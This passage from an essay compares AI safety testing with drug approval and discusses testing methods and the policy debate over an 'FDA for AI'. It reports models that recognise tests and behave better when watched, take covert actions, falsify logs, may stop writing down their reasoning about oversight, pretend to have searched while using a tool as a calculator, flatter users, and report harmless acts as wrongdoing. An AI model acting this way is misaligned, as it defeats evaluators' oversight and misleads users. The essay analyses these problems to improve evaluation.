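With AI, the source itself changes. A chatbot that can only write text cannot break into another company's servers, but an agent with software tools can. Suppose that 30% of the next failures come from abilities that earlier models lacked, and that the other 70% follow the old pattern, with its 20% chance of something new. The true chance of a new type is then:

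0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.44

The old records would still give 20%, and collecting more of them would not help, since they contain no trace of the missing 30%.

### A product that keeps changing

A drug has a fixed composition, so its trial results apply to every later tablet. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026), which reports on a workshop about medical AI, points out that AI systems can change through software updates, retraining and new patterns of use. It concludes that the comparison with drugs is useful but limited, and that researchers can still measure how these systems affect patients. A model's behaviour can also change when a developer connects it to other systems, even if nobody retrains it.

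The FDA already allows some changes to AI medical devices under a "predetermined change control plan", in which the manufacturer describes the updates it intends to make and how it will test them. According to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), the FDA's guidance asks manufacturers to keep test data separate from development. Such a plan could work for updates like the one to GPT-4o if it included the right tests. It is less suited to a model that acquires an ability its developer did not plan.

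AI tests also become less useful over time. *Certified Safe* notes that models reach the top score on almost every benchmark within a few years, after which the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them. By contrast, the 10 ms limit in thorough QT studies is no easier for a new drug to meet than it was in 2005.

### Models that recognise tests

AI models can sometimes detect that they are being tested and might behave differently as a result, which is not a concern with a tablet in a drug trial. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported on one stage in the training of OpenAI's o3 model. The model's output mentioned that it might be taking a test in 2% of alignment tests at the start of that stage and 20.6% by the end, although OpenAI had not been training it on such tests.

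Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that the model took more covert actions when the researchers removed remarks about being tested from its reasoning, and fewer when they inserted such remarks. The effect was only partial, and Hobbhahn, who works at Apollo, says the reason is unclear.

If a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and its behaviour is otherwise unaffected, then:

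measured rate of misbehaviour = true rate × (1 − share of tests recognised)

If a model misbehaves 5% of the time in real use but never when it detects a test, detecting a fifth of its tests would lower its measured rate to 4%, which is a tolerable error. Detecting 90% of them would lower the measured rate to 0.5%, a tenth of the true rate.

Newer models are better at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and scored each model by how well it separated the two. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0.89 means the model would rate a random evaluation transcript as more likely to be a test than a random transcript from real use 89% of the time. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

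Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so the study does not show how often a model considers this unprompted. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that Apollo found remarks about alignment testing in 16% of responses from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% from a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may consider the possibility of testing less often, or it may leave it out of its responses more often.

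It is also unclear how much these suspicions matter. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, which found that models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the tests.

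Adding a test after every failure could make the problem worse. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) describes how this can happen. A developer catches a model misbehaving, turns the incident into a test and improves the next model until it passes. This procedure rewards a model for no longer misbehaving, but also for getting better at working out when someone is checking, because either can let it pass.

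One of the researchers' tests gives a model a chance to falsify a log. Between late in the training stage they studied and the model's release, misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and reasoning about scoring and oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had improved for the right reasons or had learned not to write that reasoning down.

Drug screening has a weaker version of this problem. A company that selects molecules by testing them on cells could favour one that is harmless in the dish but becomes dangerous once the body breaks it down. An animal or human study can then reveal the danger, because the molecule cannot adjust to the new test.

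### Repeating tests and replaying incidents

AI developers also have an advantage over drug companies, because they can put copies of the same model in the same situation thousands of times and change one detail at a time. By the rule of three, 30,000 runs without a failure would suggest a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 in that situation. By comparison, the largest of the nine diabetes trials had 16,492 patients and took years.

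AI developers can also re-examine an incident after it happens. OpenAI ran its new mental health tests on a model it had already launched, and Anthropic built simulations from the break-ins of 2026. Rosiglitazone's investigators could not do the same, because they had no way to recover heart attacks that went unrecorded in the early trials.

But repeating a test doesn't make it more realistic, even though the estimate becomes more precise. If the model recognises all 30,000 runs as tests, they provide very little evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

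One way to look for new kinds of failure is to test models on ordinary use. In December 2025 OpenAI described "production evaluations", in which a new model responds to real conversations that users had with earlier models. According to Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, models recognised these as tests far less often than they recognised standard evaluations. The method also revealed a fault in GPT-5.1 called "calculator hacking", in which the model did sums with its web browsing tool while acting as though it had searched for information. OpenAI traced the fault to a bug in training.

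This is encouraging because no past incident had led anyone to list calculator hacking as a danger. But old conversations contain only what people asked of older models, so they will include few requests for things that only a new model can do.

### Searching for harms in advance

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, combines a list with a search. Developers that sign it must assess their most powerful models for four systemic risks, meaning risks serious enough to affect the public on a large scale:

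- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, using what they know about the model and about incidents with similar models, and must include some open-ended testing. Signing is voluntary, but EU law separately requires these developers to assess and reduce systemic risks. A regulator can easily check whether a developer tested for the four named risks but will find it much harder to check whether the developer searched properly for a fifth, so the four will probably receive most of the effort.

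A list can include harms that have not happened yet. Developers began testing whether models could help someone make a biological weapon before anyone was known to have caused mass casualties that way. In this approach, called threat modelling, testers write down the ways a system could cause harm and then check each one. *Certified Safe* gives an example from aviation, where US rules require a way for a flight attendant to enter the cockpit if the pilots become incapacitated.

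Developers can identify the right subject through threat modelling and still test the wrong aspect of it. When its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI was already testing their ability to hack, but not whether they would stay within their permitted targets. *Certified Safe* adds that harms can arise from combinations, so a model that passes a separate test for each threat may still be unsafe. For example, each of OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o had looked beneficial on its own.

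Open-ended automated audits look for problems that testers haven't named in advance. Anthropic released Petri, a tool for such audits, in October 2025. One AI model invents a situation and talks to the model under test, often over many turns and with simulated tools, and another model scores the result. Anthropic started with 111 brief instructions and tried the tool on 14 models. It found behavior that few people would have thought to test for. Some models tried to report supposed wrongdoing by a fictional employer, occasionally even when the act was plainly harmless, such as releasing clean water into the sea.

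In 2025, Anthropic tested how much such audits miss by using something like a positive control, a model it had trained to pursue a hidden objective. Three of four human teams discovered the objective, and the team that failed did not have access to the model's internal workings or training data. An automated auditor succeeded in about 13% of attempts, or 42% when it combined the findings of many separate investigations. These auditors can therefore find hidden problems, but a clean report from one of them is weak evidence of safety.

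Using several AI models as judges may help less than it seems. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* cites early evidence, much of it not yet peer reviewed, that judges from different model families make some of the same errors.

### Staged release as an outcome trial

The closest AI equivalent of an outcome trial is a staged release, in which a developer gives a new model to a small group, monitors the results and then expands access. If the developer chooses the group at random and everyone else keeps the old model, it can compare the two groups, as investigators compare patients on a drug with patients on a placebo. Because people are using the model for real purposes, its inputs are less likely to look like a test.

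ChatGPT has enough users for a trial to detect a small increase in a rare problem. In 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a new version raised this to 0.16%. By the formula that gave 611 events for the diabetes trials, a developer would need about 10,000 such users in total, across the old and new versions, for a 90% chance of detecting the increase. That would mean following about 3.3 million people in each group for one week. The two groups together would be about 1.3% of the 500 million people who were using ChatGPT weekly in April 2025.

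A real comparison would need more people, because automated detection of these conversations is unreliable. It would still measure a marker rather than the harm itself, because a developer usually sees only what people type, whereas investigators in an outcome trial find out who has died or gone into hospital. OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update was misleading because it measured whether users liked the replies.

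Many staged releases do not choose their first users at random. In June 2026 OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of US companies at the government's request, before releasing it publicly on 9 July. Such companies may be more careful than the public, much as people in drug trials are often healthier than later patients.

A staged release also works only if any harm to the first group falls short of disaster and appears before the next group receives the model. It fails if one early user can cause a catastrophe or if the damage takes years to become visible. A staged release also begins too late for failures inside the developer's own systems, such as the attack on Hugging Face. Even so, IAPS's policy paper *Evaluation Awareness* recommends stronger safeguards after release as part of the response to models that recognise tests.

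### The debate over an "FDA for AI"

Many of these arguments come up in a political dispute over whether governments should approve AI models as the FDA approves drugs. *Certified Safe* sets out a detailed scheme, based mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft. A developer would need permission before a very large training run. During training, the developer and the regulator would agree on a list of requirements and an experiment for each, and the developer could release the model only after meeting them all.

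The proposal itself calls the difficulty of writing that list "perhaps the most threatening of all challenges", because nobody knows which requirements would together show that a model is ready for release.

Carpenter and Ezell make a related objection in "An FDA for AI?" (2024), which *Certified Safe* quotes. They write that drug approval belongs to a "world of large samples and well-defined risks", which they think AI fits poorly. But they also credit approval with giving drug companies a strong incentive to behave well towards the regulator, because the companies depend on a steady stream of new products and the same regulator will judge the next one. *Certified Safe* argues that AI developers would have the same incentive, since newer models soon overtake each one they release.

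It also suggests that large-scale testing in a secure environment could substitute for some of the FDA's decades of experience. That suggestion looks weaker now that models can often detect when they are being tested.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that AI regulation start with a duty to notify the government of large training runs. Regulators could later require a risk assessment and eventually approve some runs in advance, as they do with rocket launches. Phasing in the rules would give regulators time to learn what to ask for. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) compares approval of aircraft, drugs and nuclear plants, and says an AI scheme would need more flexibility than any of those has had.

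In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said the administration was studying a process to release AI models after they had "been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reports that technology companies and other officials objected. The order President Trump signed in June set up a voluntary review before release and ruled out mandatory licensing.

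Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that the review should be mandatory, at least for hacking. Testers can judge fairly objectively whether a model can exploit a software flaw, so a regulator can set a threshold for it. Many other harms are unknown or hard to measure. The proposal therefore amounts to requiring approval for the listed dangers that testers can already measure well.

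Events that month showed what can happen without a published list. The government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable model, and Anthropic shut the model down for everyone because it had no other way to enforce the restriction. Dean Ball, a former White House official, complained in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to win approval.

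Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, opposes FDA-style approval, which he expects to help established companies and punish those out of political favour. Yet he considers the informal system worse in some ways, because a formal one would at least require officials to publish their reasons and allow appeals. His argument supports listed tests because they limit what officials can demand, regardless of how many dangers the tests catch.

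Leaders of AI companies want tests too, but disagree about who should run them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the government to be able to block models that fail mandatory tests (Turan, 2026, *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers a standards body funded by AI companies and backed by the government. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, this body would test for cyber, biological and deception risks, and testing would be voluntary at first. That list would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face, but not GPT-4o's flattery or the replies to people in distress.

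Others are more concerned about independence. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) points out that drug companies must run trials within a framework the FDA sets, while most of the people able to evaluate advanced AI work for the companies that build it. *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) calls for independent standards and auditors instead of a regulator under White House control.

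In October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI, called for an FDA-style approval system (Shibu, 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*). Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, prefers to use existing laws in each industry. He sees some merit in requiring developers to evaluate internal models before using them to build new ones, but asks who would set the criteria and decide whether a model was safe enough.

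US drug law addresses Lorica's question by giving the FDA discretion, so the agency could ask for QT studies and later for diabetes outcome trials without waiting for Congress. An AI regulator would need similar freedom to add tests for unforeseen dangers. But that freedom would also let it make the arbitrary demands that Londoño fears, unless it had to publish its reasons and developers could appeal.
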